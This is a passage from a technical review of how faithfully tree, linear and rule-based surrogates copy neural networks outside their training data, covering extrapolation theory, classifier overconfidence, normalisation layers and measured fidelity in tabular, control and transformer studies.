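Even the perfect copy in the last row has a gap of 8 at $x = 10$. The clipping identity explains why. For any surrogate that satisfies it, $g(x) = g(\text{clip}(x))$, and therefore

$$f(x) - g(x) = \big[f(x) - f(\text{clip}(x))\big] + \big[f(\text{clip}(x)) - g(\text{clip}(x))\big]$$

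The first bracket is the change in the network's output from the edge of the training range to the input. The second is the surrogate's error at the edge, which is the only part a better fit can reduce. In the eight-leaf example, the first bracket is 8 at $x = 10$ and the second is 0.125.

More data from the same range does not close the gap either. Every threshold still lies between 0 and 2, and every leaf averages network outputs that are at most 3. The gap at any $x$ above 2 is therefore at least $x - 2$.

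Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with twelve hidden units on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, using from 5 to 150 points. With more points, the error against the true curve inside that range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The improvement came mostly from better placement of the kinks. Extra data also helps a tree learner place its thresholds, but only inside the training range.

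*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) provides similar evidence from real data, although it measures prediction intervals against true values and not fidelity. It compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, with every method tuned only on data from the training conditions. The gains from tuning carried over to new data from those conditions and to a mild shift, but they were almost unrelated to the improvement on the hardest tests (a rank correlation of 0.04). In five of the data sets, those tests contained only inputs beyond the training range, such as concrete older than any specimen used for training. The paper also found that the intervals of tree-based methods stop changing beyond that range.

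Surrogates other than trees also have this problem, because the network's outputs in the training range do not determine its tail slope. Adding a third unit, $-2\max(0,\ x - 2)$, to the example network changes the tail slope from 1 to −1 but leaves the outputs in the training range the same. At $x = 10$ the two networks output 11 and −5, so any surrogate fitted only to the training range, even another neural network, is off by at least 8 for one of them.

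Shen and Meinshausen give a general measure of this ambiguity. For a class of functions, they take two members that agree perfectly on the training data and ask how much they can differ within a distance $\delta$ of it. The answer depends on the class:

- Linear functions cannot differ at all, provided the data determine them.
- Functions whose slope never exceeds $L$ can differ by up to $2L\delta$.
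- Functions that only have to be monotone can differ by any amount.

The second case offers some justification for flat tails. Suppose an analyst knows the example network's outputs from 0 to 2 and knows that its slope always stays between $-2$ and $2$. At $x = 10$, the network could then output anything from $3 - 16 = -13$ to $3 + 16 = 19$. The constant 3 is the midpoint of this range, so its worst-case gap of 16 is the smallest possible. A flat tail is therefore a cautious guess for an analyst who knows nothing else about the network, though one who has the weights can calculate the slope and make a better prediction.

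A network can supply outputs for any input, so an analyst could fit the tree to a wider range. With eight equal leaves from 0 to 10, the gap at $x = 10$ falls from 8.125 to 0.625. But each leaf is now 1.25 wide, so fidelity between 0 and 2 drops from 0.983 to 0.57. Keeping the original leaf width would take 40 leaves and make the tree much harder to read. Beyond 10, the gap again grows by 1 for each unit of $x$.

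### What the guarantee covers

The proof applies only when the network outputs a number rather than a class label, the input can move along a ray without limit, and the network's tail slope on that ray is not zero.

For a network with one hidden layer, a tail slope of zero in both of two opposite directions is unusual. The tail slope was $S(v) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot v)$, and since $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$,

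$$S(v) - S(-v) = \Big(\sum_i a_i w_i\Big) \cdot v$$

If the right-hand side is nonzero, at least one of the two slopes is nonzero. In the worked example the sum is $2 - 1 = 1$, so the network cannot be flat at both ends. With several features, if the vector $\sum_i a_i w_i$ is nonzero, the network has a nonzero slope on at least one end of every line in the input space that is not perpendicular to that vector.

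The proof does not imply that the gap grows steadily from the edge of the data. The earlier network with three hidden units outputs 4 at the edge of its training range, rises to 18 at $x_1 = 10$, and then falls by 1 per unit. The gap between this network and a tree that stays at 4 would grow to 14, shrink to zero at $x_1 = 24$, and then grow without limit. An analyst who tested the surrogate near $x_1 = 24$ would find excellent agreement.

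The gap at realistic distances depends on the network's slope. If the bank's network rises by 0.01 per year of age beyond 60, a tree that matches it at 60 is off by only 0.15 at 75. With a slope of 1 per year, the tree would be off by 15.

A growing gap also doesn't show which model is closer to the truth. If the true function in the worked example continues as $x + 1$, the network is exactly right at $x = 10$ and the tree is off by 8.125. If the true function instead levels off at 3, the tree is off by 0.125 and the network by 8. The data between 0 and 2 are the same in both cases. The GELU network trained on $x^2$ and any tree copied from it would both be badly wrong at $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000.

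Eshbaugh found a case in real data where the surrogate was more accurate than the network. Eshbaugh trained a ReLU network to predict California house prices using homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. On the 10% of homes with the highest incomes, the root mean squared error against the true prices was 0.93 for the network and 0.84 for the surrogate. The surrogate was never trained on the true prices, so its straight line probably extrapolated better by luck.

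Wei and colleagues treat a large difference between two models as a reason to investigate, not as a fault in either one. They compared a decision tree with an additive model on mortgage applications. For some applicants with very high debts relative to income, the tree predicted a low probability of approval. The additive model predicted a much higher one because it gave a lot of weight to a request for preapproval. The researchers suggest that an expert might prefer the tree in this case. In another leaf, the tree gave every applicant a probability of 0.652, while the additive model gave lower probabilities to those with small incomes and large loans relative to the property's value. The researchers think an expert might prefer the additive model for these applicants.

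## Cases in which the gap stays bounded

The gap has an upper limit for classifiers, for inputs with natural limits and for networks that level off. The proof that the gap must grow does not cover these cases, but the gap can still be large enough to make the surrogate useless.

### Classifiers

A ReLU classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

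$$P_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues assumes that no two classes have the same list of slopes in any linear region. For almost every input $x$, there is then a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} P_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof starts in the ray's last linear region, where each score is a straight line, $f_k(\alpha x) = s_k \alpha + a_k$. Let $k$ be the class with the steepest slope. Dividing the fraction by its numerator gives

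$$P_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k} e^{-(s_k - s_r)\alpha + a_r - a_k}}$$

Every exponent tends to negative infinity, so the sum tends to zero. Ties for the steepest slope can occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume.

The slopes also determine how soon the network becomes nearly certain. If two classes start with equal scores that move apart by 1 per year of age, its confidence rises from 50% to 99% in under five years, compared with 46 years if they move apart by 0.1 per year.

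Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate the condition on the slopes. That is plausible for large image networks but less so for small networks. The earlier network $2\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ is flat at zero for negative $x$. If its output were the difference between two class scores, both classes would have a probability of 50% at every negative $x$, however far out.

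The theorem scales all the features together, but often only one of them grows. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of the disease from a brain scan and a date. They extend the theorem to the case where time increases and the scan stays the same, by treating the scan's contribution to each first-layer unit as part of that unit's constant. Their result requires the classes' slopes to differ in the growing feature itself, which is a slightly stronger condition than the one they state. A network whose output doesn't depend on time could meet their stated condition, but its confidence would stay constant as time increased. They report that a network can become nearly certain just a few years beyond the data.

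A classification tree's probabilities stay fixed far from the data, because each leaf stores the share of its fitting examples that belong to each class. If the leaf gives probability $p$ to the class whose probability under the network approaches 1, the gap between the two probabilities approaches $1 - p$. This limit is 0.1 when $p = 0.9$ and 0.98 when $p = 0.02$.

### Labels that agree or disagree forever

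Along almost every ray, the network's label and the tree's label both eventually stop changing. From then on, they either always agree or always disagree, and data from the training range cannot determine which.

Suppose a network with one feature has log-odds of $x - 2$ for "yes", and its training data range from 0 to 4. A tree with one split at 2 gives the same label as the network everywhere, including outside that range. Adding the unit $-2\max(0,\ x - 5)$ to the network changes nothing up to $x = 5$, but beyond that the log-odds are $8 - x$, so the network's label is "no" for every $x$ above 8, while the tree's is still "yes".

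If the tree's leaves store the network's average probability and the inputs are spread evenly, the right-hand leaf outputs 0.717. The table compares this output with those of both versions of the network.

| $x$ | Network | Network's probability | Probability gap | Log-odds gap | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Either version | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 10 | Original | 1.00 | 0.28 | 7.1 | Yes |
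| 10 | With extra unit | 0.12 | 0.60 | 2.9 | No |
| 20 | Original | 1.00 | 0.28 | 17.1 | Yes |
| 20 | With extra unit | 0.00 | 0.72 | 12.9 | No |

The tree's labels match the original network's at any distance from the training data, but the gap in log-odds grows without limit. An analyst who only needs the decision can ignore that growth, but it matters to anyone who uses the scores, for example to rank applicants, because the tree gives everyone in the leaf the same score.

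With several features, permanent disagreement between the tree's labels and the network's can be unavoidable. Suppose the network's log-odds are $x_1 - x_2$. If both features increase without limit, the network's label depends on which one increases faster. An ordinary tree ends in the same leaf whichever increases faster, so its label eventually differs from the network's for half of the directions in which both features increase.

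Some classifiers are designed to assign a new label far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds a class for unfamiliar inputs, whose score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's outputs. Far out on a ray, this score grows with the square of the distance while the ordinary scores grow linearly, so the extra class eventually has the highest score along almost every ray. A surrogate fitted to familiar inputs would have few or no training examples of that class, so it would still output an ordinary label there and disagree with the network at all greater distances.

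### Inputs with natural limits

Percentages, pixels and yes/no answers cannot increase forever. For a tree that satisfies the clipping identity, the gap at any input is then at most

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le L\,\lVert x - \text{clip}(x) \rVert + |f(\text{clip}(x)) - g(\text{clip}(x))|$$

where $L$ is the network's steepest slope in any linear region. Suppose a bank records what percentage of their credit limit customers use, and the data run from 10 to 70. If the network's output changes by at most 0.2 per percentage point, moving from 70 to 100 adds at most 6 to the gap.

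A yes/no feature normally takes both values in the data, so clipping leaves it unchanged and the first term is zero. The remaining gap is on unseen combinations, and the formula does not limit it further. Twenty yes/no features give about a million possible inputs, few enough to compare the two models on all of them.

For images, the limit is too loose to be of much use. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, so the distance between an all-black and an all-white image is $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Even a slope of 1 would allow a score to change by 28, more than enough to turn near-certainty about one class into near-certainty about another.

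Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because it needs an unlimited domain. In practical tests, they multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. The scaled images were mostly invalid because many pixels exceeded the maximum value. But when the researchers capped those pixels at the maximum, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the median factor was 8.1, so capping would leave about 88% of the values at their maximum and the image almost white.

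The same networks were less confident on noise that had not been scaled up in this way. The digit network's confidence averaged 0.46 on smoothed noise and 0.99 on real digits. For CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.83 and 0.95. Confidence also fell on photographs from other data sets, so unfamiliar images do not generally make a network more certain.

### Networks that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied this effect more widely in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, using seven image data sets and one of Amazon reviews. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer. The unfamiliar test data included sketches of the objects in the training photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and blurred faces.

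The networks learned one of three tasks, each with its own loss function. With cross-entropy, they predicted class probabilities. With squared error, they predicted the reward for each possible answer, including abstaining. With Gaussian negative log-likelihood, they predicted the mean and standard deviation of a number, such as a person's age.

Kang and colleagues scored how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The score is the average probability the classifier assigns to test examples being from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

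They then measured how far each network's outputs were from the "optimal constant solution", the single output that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input. For class probabilities, this constant is the share of each class in the training data. For squared error, it is the average target, and for the third loss, it is a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the targets.

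The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the outputs came to this constant. The trend was similar for all three losses and for both images and text. The networks' predicted standard deviations increased, so the outputs were not simply getting smaller.

In the reward task, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten classes, always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. The networks did abstain more often as Kang and colleagues added noise to the images.

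The Amazon reviews are weaker evidence than the images. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only incorrectly classified reviews in the unfamiliar test set. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could by itself bring the outputs closer to the constant. The researchers acknowledge that the unfamiliarity score can be high for a test set that contains just one familiar kind of image, even though the network handles it well.

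Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10. The weight matrices in the later layers respond mainly to a few directions, and the hidden values for familiar images lie largely along them. Rotating the images or adding noise moved the hidden values away from these directions, so multiplying by the weights produced a weaker signal, which weakened further from layer to layer. The constants in the remaining layers then determine most of the output, and on their own they produced almost exactly the optimal constant solution. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

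Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead the network, the signal became stronger and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that predicts age from faces drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but predicted higher ages when the images contained scattered noisy pixels. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

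### Scaling an input up and corrupting it

The drift towards a constant and Hein's theorem can both hold for the same network, because they concern different changes to the input. Take a network that responds to only one direction $u$, a vector of length 1:

$$f(x) = b + 10\max(0,\ u \cdot x)$$

A familiar input of length 1 that points along $u$ produces the output $b + 10$. If a corruption rotates the input by 80 degrees without changing its length, the output falls to $b + 1.7$, close to the constant $b$. Multiplying the corrupted input by 100 then raises the output to $b + 174$.

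Kang and colleagues' theory fits this picture. They analyse ReLU networks without bias terms in the hidden layers, trained by gradient descent with very small steps, and show that sufficiently deep and wide ones come to respond to almost only one direction in each layer. If the hidden values in any layer miss this direction, the final output is small. But the analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1. In a network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$, so longer inputs could make even a small nonzero output arbitrarily large.

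The number of features matters because two random directions in $d$ dimensions are usually close to perpendicular when $d$ is large. The typical cosine of the angle between them is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.04 for 784 pixels and 0.7 for two features. Real corruptions are not random directions, but an unfamiliar image can differ from the training data in far more directions that the network barely responds to than an unfamiliar bank customer's record can.

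Rocha and colleagues give high dimension, softmax outputs and normalisation layers as reasons for the drift. Their claim that networks diverge covers only regression networks without normalisation. High dimension seems the best of these explanations. Softmax keeps probabilities bounded, but it also allows the near-certain predictions in Hein's theorem, and Kang and colleagues also saw the signal shrink in networks without normalisation layers.

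More recent measurements cast doubt on how general the shrinking is. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured the length of the feature vector just before the final layer in networks trained on ImageNet. The vector tended to be longer for natural photographs of unfamiliar objects than for ImageNet photographs, but it was often short for black or single-colour images. A long feature vector need not produce extreme outputs, because it may not point in the directions of the final layer's weights. The result therefore counts against shrinking features as a general explanation of the drift in the outputs, but it does not refute the drift itself.

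### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation limits the output even when the input is scaled up. It takes the $n$ values $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in a layer, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{LN}(z)_i = \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose this step follows the first linear layer. Along the ray $x_0 + tv$, the incoming values are $tp + q$, with $p = Wv$ and $q = Wx_0 + b$. For large $t$, their mean and standard deviation also grow in proportion to $t$, so

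$$\text{LN}(tp + q) \to \frac{p - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{sd}(p)}$$

provided that the entries of $p$ are not all equal. The later layers receive values that settle down, and the output approaches a constant. This constant depends on the direction $v$ but not on the starting point.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to expected outputs that grow without limit. With a single such layer anywhere in the network, the expected output is bounded for every training set. For $n$ examples with targets $y_i$, a bound of this kind is

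$$|E[f(x)]| \le \sqrt{\frac{Cn}{\lambda}}\ \max_i |y_i|$$

Here $C$ is the largest value that the network's tangent kernel $K(x, x)$ can take, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for the training data. (The paper prints the square root of the largest target instead of the target itself. That cannot hold in general, because doubling all the targets doubles the expected prediction. The version above follows from the same limit on the kernel.)

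In a finite network whose layers follow one another in sequence, the normalised values form a vector of length at most $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of units in the layer. The output is therefore bounded for any fixed weights. The bound depends on the weights, and Ziomek and colleagues prove that no single bound covers all the weights that fit the training data best.

Finite ReLU networks trained on a sine curve, a line and a parabola continued the trend at the edge of the data when they had no layer normalisation, but soon levelled off when they did.

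In a test on real data, researchers trained these networks and boosted trees to predict a measure of protein structure. They trained the models on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested them on larger ones. Against the true values, R² was 0.50 for the network with layer normalisation, 0.31 for the network without it and 0.27 for XGBoost. On proteins within the training size range, all the models scored between 0.58 and 0.61.

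These accuracy figures also imply a minimum disagreement. The typical errors of the normalised network and XGBoost were about 0.71 and 0.85 standard deviations of the target, so their predictions must have differed by at least 0.15 standard deviations, even though both models have bounded outputs.

Batch normalisation does not guarantee a bounded gap. After training, it subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation, both estimated from the training data. This is an affine step, so a ReLU network that contains it is still piecewise affine, and Hein's theorem still applies. Rashid and colleagues note that class scores stay bounded with layer normalisation but not necessarily with batch normalisation.

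### Whether the tree's constant matches

Even if a network drifts to a constant, a tree surrogate usually levels off at a different one. With squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average training target. A tree surrogate with no splits would normally output almost the same value, because it would return the average of the trained network's outputs on the training data, but a tree with splits returns the average within a single leaf.

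Suppose the bank's network outputs 5 on average, and 8 for older customers with high incomes. If its output drifted to 5 for a very old and very rich customer, the tree would still output 8, and the gap would stay at 3. The gap would be largest in the leaves whose values differ most from the average, often those at the edges of the data. It could not exceed the difference between the network's largest and smallest outputs on the fitting data, because the 5 and the 8 are both averages of those outputs.

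This limit does not apply to networks that level off for other reasons. The earlier sigmoid network levels off near 20 in one tail and 23 in the other, which would be at least about 11 and 14, respectively, above any leaf fitted to its outputs in the training range.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes an extreme case among tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that predict outcomes in tables of data. If inputs are so unfamiliar that the model gives nearly equal weight to all the training examples, it makes the same prediction for all of them, whichever direction they lie in. A tree surrogate whose outermost leaves output 2 on one side and 8 on the other must therefore differ from the model by at least 3 on one side.

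Rocha and colleagues consider drift to a constant in some respects more dangerous than divergence, because a plausible middle value raises less suspicion than an extreme one. The same applies to surrogates, since a gap of 3 between two ordinary-looking outputs is easier to overlook than a gap of 1,000.

For most tree surrogates, though, the network is more likely to continue in a straight line. The trees and additive models described earlier mostly copy models with short lists of features, whereas the evidence for the drift comes from images and text. In one of the engineering data sets that Lawal and colleagues used, the models predict a building's heating load from features such as its window area. They trained the models on all but the highest level of window area and tested them on that level. The tree-based predictions stayed at their values from the edge of the training range, while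 a group of neural networks continued the upward trend.

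## Measured fidelity of surrogates under distribution shift

Few published experiments compare a surrogate with its own network on inputs unlike those used for fitting. The hadron and ecosystem studies compared separately trained models with the truth, and the shipping study copied a formula instead of a network. Direct measurements exist mainly for linear models and sets of rules. For trees, most of the evidence comes from control tasks, where researchers usually report the tree's score rather than how often it agrees with the network. Direct tests of additive models with curved shape functions are even rarer.

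### House prices outside the fitted incomes

In the California house-price experiment, Eshbaugh also measured the linear surrogate's fidelity on the middle 80% of incomes, which were used for fitting, and on the lowest and highest tenths. The network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. In the table, fidelity is R² against the network's predictions, and the errors are root mean squared errors against the true prices.

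| Incomes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

A linear surrogate can follow a ReLU network beyond the data if their slopes are similar. The result at high incomes is consistent with this, since the mean squared gap between the surrogate and the network stayed roughly proportional to the variance of the network's output. But it is weak evidence that their income slopes match, because the homes also differ in other features, and agreement on those could keep R² from falling. Outside the fitted range of incomes, a tree could follow only the changes in the network's output that come from those other features.

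At low incomes, fidelity fell by more than half. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network being highly nonlinear there. However, R² can fall even if the gap between the surrogate's and the network's predictions does not grow. If the network's predictions had about half as much variance for low-income homes as for the middle group, the same mean squared gap would lower R² from 0.65 to 0.29. Eshbaugh reports both models' errors against the true prices but not the size of the gap between their predictions, which would show whether it grew.

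Fidelity was a poor guide to accuracy in this experiment. The surrogate's error was smallest at low incomes, where its fidelity was worst. Fidelity did not visibly change between the middle and highest incomes, even though the network's error nearly doubled and the surrogate went from clearly less accurate than the network to more accurate.

### Rules and linear models in new populations

In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) fitted surrogates to a five-layer neural network using data from one place, then measured how often the surrogates and the network gave the same label, both there and in a second place. The data covered 31,000 defendants released on bail in two states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 patients in two California counties. The labels recorded whether a defendant committed new crimes, a student graduated on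 time, or a patient had diabetes.

Three of the surrogates came from existing methods. LIME and SHAP each explain a single prediction by fitting a linear model around one input. To cover the whole network, the researchers kept a few representative inputs and gave every new input the linear model of the nearest one. MUSE produces a two-level set of if-then rules.

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared these with their own method, ROPE, which fits a surrogate to shifted copies of the training data. They tested ROPE with a single logistic regression, a linear classifier, and with a single rule set. They also divided the data into clusters and fitted a separate model to each. The table gives the percentage of matching labels, first in the original location and then in the new one.

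| Surrogate | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79 → 64 | 68 → 57 | 81 → 69 |
| SHAP | 76 → 66 | 67 → 59 | 83 → 68 |
| MUSE rules | 75 → 59 | 66 → 51 | 79 → 61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 61 → 59 | 57 → 57 | 70 → 68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64 → 61 | 65 → 63 | 73 → 69 |
| ROPE, clustered linear models | 79 → 74 | 70 → 69 | 82 → 76 |
| ROPE, clustered rule sets | 82 → 77 | 73 → 71 | 84 → 78 |

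The MUSE rules lost 15 to 18 percentage points of fidelity, while LIME and SHAP lost 8 to 15. For students in the new district, the MUSE rules agreed with the network 51% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Lakkaraju and colleagues think MUSE did worst because it relies entirely on the training data, whereas LIME and SHAP also sample altered inputs. That is plausible, but the methods also use different kinds of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

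These losses probably come mainly from groups and combinations of feature values that were rare or missing in the training data. Flat tails probably matter less, because most people in another county or state have feature values within the training range.

An ordinary surrogate minimises its average disagreement with the network on the training data. ROPE instead considers a set $\Delta$ of small shifts and minimises the average of the worst disagreement within that set:

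$$\min_g\ E\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell\big(g(x + \delta),\ f(x + \delta)\big)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the disagreement at one input. A shift may change each feature by at most $\delta_{\max}$, and a limit on the total change favours shifts that alter only a few features. For linear surrogates, ROPE estimates the worst shift from the gradient of the loss at each training step and adjusts the surrogate at the shifted input. Rules have no gradient, so ROPE draws random shifts and penalises a rule if its label differs from the network's at any of them.

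A surrogate that relies on the wrong one of two correlated features can agree with the network on every training example. Shifting one feature at a time can reveal the difference, because some of the shifted inputs combine feature values that no real person has.

For numerical outputs, Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that if the average worst-case gap is at most $\varepsilon$, then changing one feature by up to $\delta_{\max}$ changes the two models' outputs by amounts that differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. This is because the surrogate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ both before and after the change. The guarantee does not cover larger shifts, so a rule set fitted this way can still be far from the network at distant inputs.

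A surrogate that loses little fidelity under shift can still be less faithful than one that loses more, so the small losses that Lakkaraju and colleagues emphasise can mislead. On the bail data, the single linear model lost only 2 points, but it started with lower fidelity than LIME and SHAP and still agreed with the network less often than either in the new state. A single ROPE rule set did beat MUSE in all three new places, by 2, 12 and 8 points, after starting 11, 1 and 6 points lower.

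The clustered versions were the best overall, matching or nearly matching the existing methods in the original place and beating all of them in the new one. Part of this advantage may come from the clustering, since the comparison didn't include clustered surrogates fitted in the ordinary way.

The researchers also created artificial data with two to ten features and changed the features' correlations, means or variances after fitting. The MUSE rules lost the most fidelity in each case, and even small changes in the means affected them. When the correlations changed, ROPE surrogates lost less than 10% of their fidelity. However, these networks were trained on random labels, so their outputs may have been more irregular than those of a network trained on a real task.

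### Tree copies of control policies

A control policy chooses an action based on the current state. In the video game Pong, for example, it chooses which way to move the paddle given the ball's position. When a tree replaces the network, the tree's actions determine which states come next. One wrong move can lead to a state that the network would never have reached and that the tree's training data did not cover. Further wrong moves then become more likely, so the tree creates its own distribution shift.

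Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound on the damage. Suppose the tree's action differs from the network's in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the network visits, and each step costs at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the total costs $J$ satisfy

$$J(\text{tree}) \le J(\text{network}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

An error can occur at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps, so an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step spoils at most $T^2\varepsilon$ steps on average. With 1,000 steps and 99.9% fidelity on the network's own states, this bound is 1,000, which is every step in the task. Fidelity that high therefore gives no useful guarantee for a task of that length.

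In Pong, a tree fitted only to states the network had visited scored −7.6, while the network scored 21.0. Li and colleagues report that this tree's fidelity was equivalent to that of much more successful trees.

The usual remedy is to run the tree, label the states it reaches with the network's actions, add them to the fitting data and fit a new tree. VIPER, a method for extracting trees from policies, does this repeatedly. But some of the added states never occur when the network is in control, and these still influence the splits of a small tree.

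Li and colleagues propose fitting the tree to states the network visits and weighting each possible error by the reward it would lose. With trees limited to a size of 80, this method scored about as well as VIPER in Pong. Its trees also visited states distributed more like the network's, with a statistical distance of 0.09, against 0.34 for VIPER.

These scores show that new states can ruin a tree's performance, but they don't measure how often the tree and the network disagree in those states. Anyone using VIPER could measure this directly, because the procedure already collects the network's action for each state the tree reaches.

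Scores can also be low for other reasons. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned about as much reward as their networks in most tasks but much less in HalfCheetah and Walker2D, which simulate running and walking. The paper attributes this to too few leaves. Drift into new states may also have contributed, but the rewards alone are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

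Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, fitted surrogates to a network's decisions on an 8-by-8 grid and then ran them on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids. The task was DoorKey, in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Decision trees that tested cell coordinates matched the network on the original grid but earned no reward on the other two. A list of nine rules about objects and directions, such as the key, the door and "left", earned 0.947 on the smaller grid and 0.988 on the larger one, close to the network's own results.

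The clipping identity explains part of the trees' failure. On the larger grid, many cells lie beyond the highest coordinate in the fitting data, and the trees give them the same outputs as cells at the edge of that range. On the smaller grid, every coordinate is within the training range, but the same coordinates correspond to different places relative to the door and the goal. Garrido-Merchán credits the rule list's success to its relational features, not its form. This fits the fact that every rule list has an equivalent tree, so a tree that tested the same relations should transfer equally well.

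The rewards in DoorKey suggest that the rule list continued to follow the network, but reward does not measure fidelity. In a smaller task with 16,944 reachable states, Garrido-Merchán edited the extracted rules to increase their reward. When the network had stopped training early, the edited rules agreed with it on only about 71% of decisions, yet they earned more reward than the network in all 15 training runs.

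A surrogate can also get a perfect score while behaving differently from its network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a network that balances a pole on a cart into a tree of depth seven. They added noise to the network's actions while collecting data so that the tree could learn how the network recovers from near-failures. The tree kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between pushing left and right. The pole swung back and forth under the tree, while the network held it almost still. The paper reports a swing of about 0.5 radians, which cannot be right because an episode ends at 0.21, so only the qualitative difference is reliable.

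Researchers can compare the outcomes when the surrogate and the network are each in control. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of groups of five to seven drones into decision trees. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions in held-out samples from the same kind of flights. Farooq and Iqbal then used a mathematical model built from the trees to calculate the probability of events such as collisions, and the results were within 0.6 percentage points of those from simulations of the original networks. Unlike held-out fidelity, this check covers the states that the trees' own actions lead to, but only under the conditions of the original task. The trees were also hard to read, with about 1,800 internal nodes each at a depth of 15.

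### Simplified language models

Friedman and colleagues measured fidelity on several kinds of new input, but they simplified only one part of each network. The networks were small transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's attention layer gives each position in a text a query vector and a key vector. It compares a position's query with the keys of earlier positions to compute weights, which determine how much each earlier position contributes to the next prediction.

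The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict closing brackets, each of which must match the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. They then tested the models on three kinds of string:

- familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets with different bracket types
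- patterns that did not occur in training
- nesting deeper than ten levels

The original models were almost perfect on familiar and new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

One simplification, clustering, replaced every query and key with the nearest of a fixed set of vectors computed from 1,000 training strings. A cluster, like a leaf of a tree, assigns the same value to everything in it. Another, projection, kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most. Projection is linear, so the simplified vectors can still move beyond their training range.

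Both simplifications matched the original model well on familiar patterns, where projection onto just four directions left nearly 100% of predictions unchanged. They matched it less well on new patterns and deeper nesting. An analyst who studied only the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

Keeping a linear part of the network was not enough for high fidelity on new inputs. Projection removes directions that vary little on familiar strings, but those directions can matter on new ones. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original network succeeded. The researchers suggest that including deeper strings when computing the clusters might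 help.

Another simplification, one-hot attention, needs no data and gives all the weight to the earlier position with the highest score. It matched the original model on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. On those inputs, the original often gave the most weight to the correct bracket but also gave too much to others. One-hot attention's lower fidelity therefore came partly from correcting the original's mistakes, and an analyst relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

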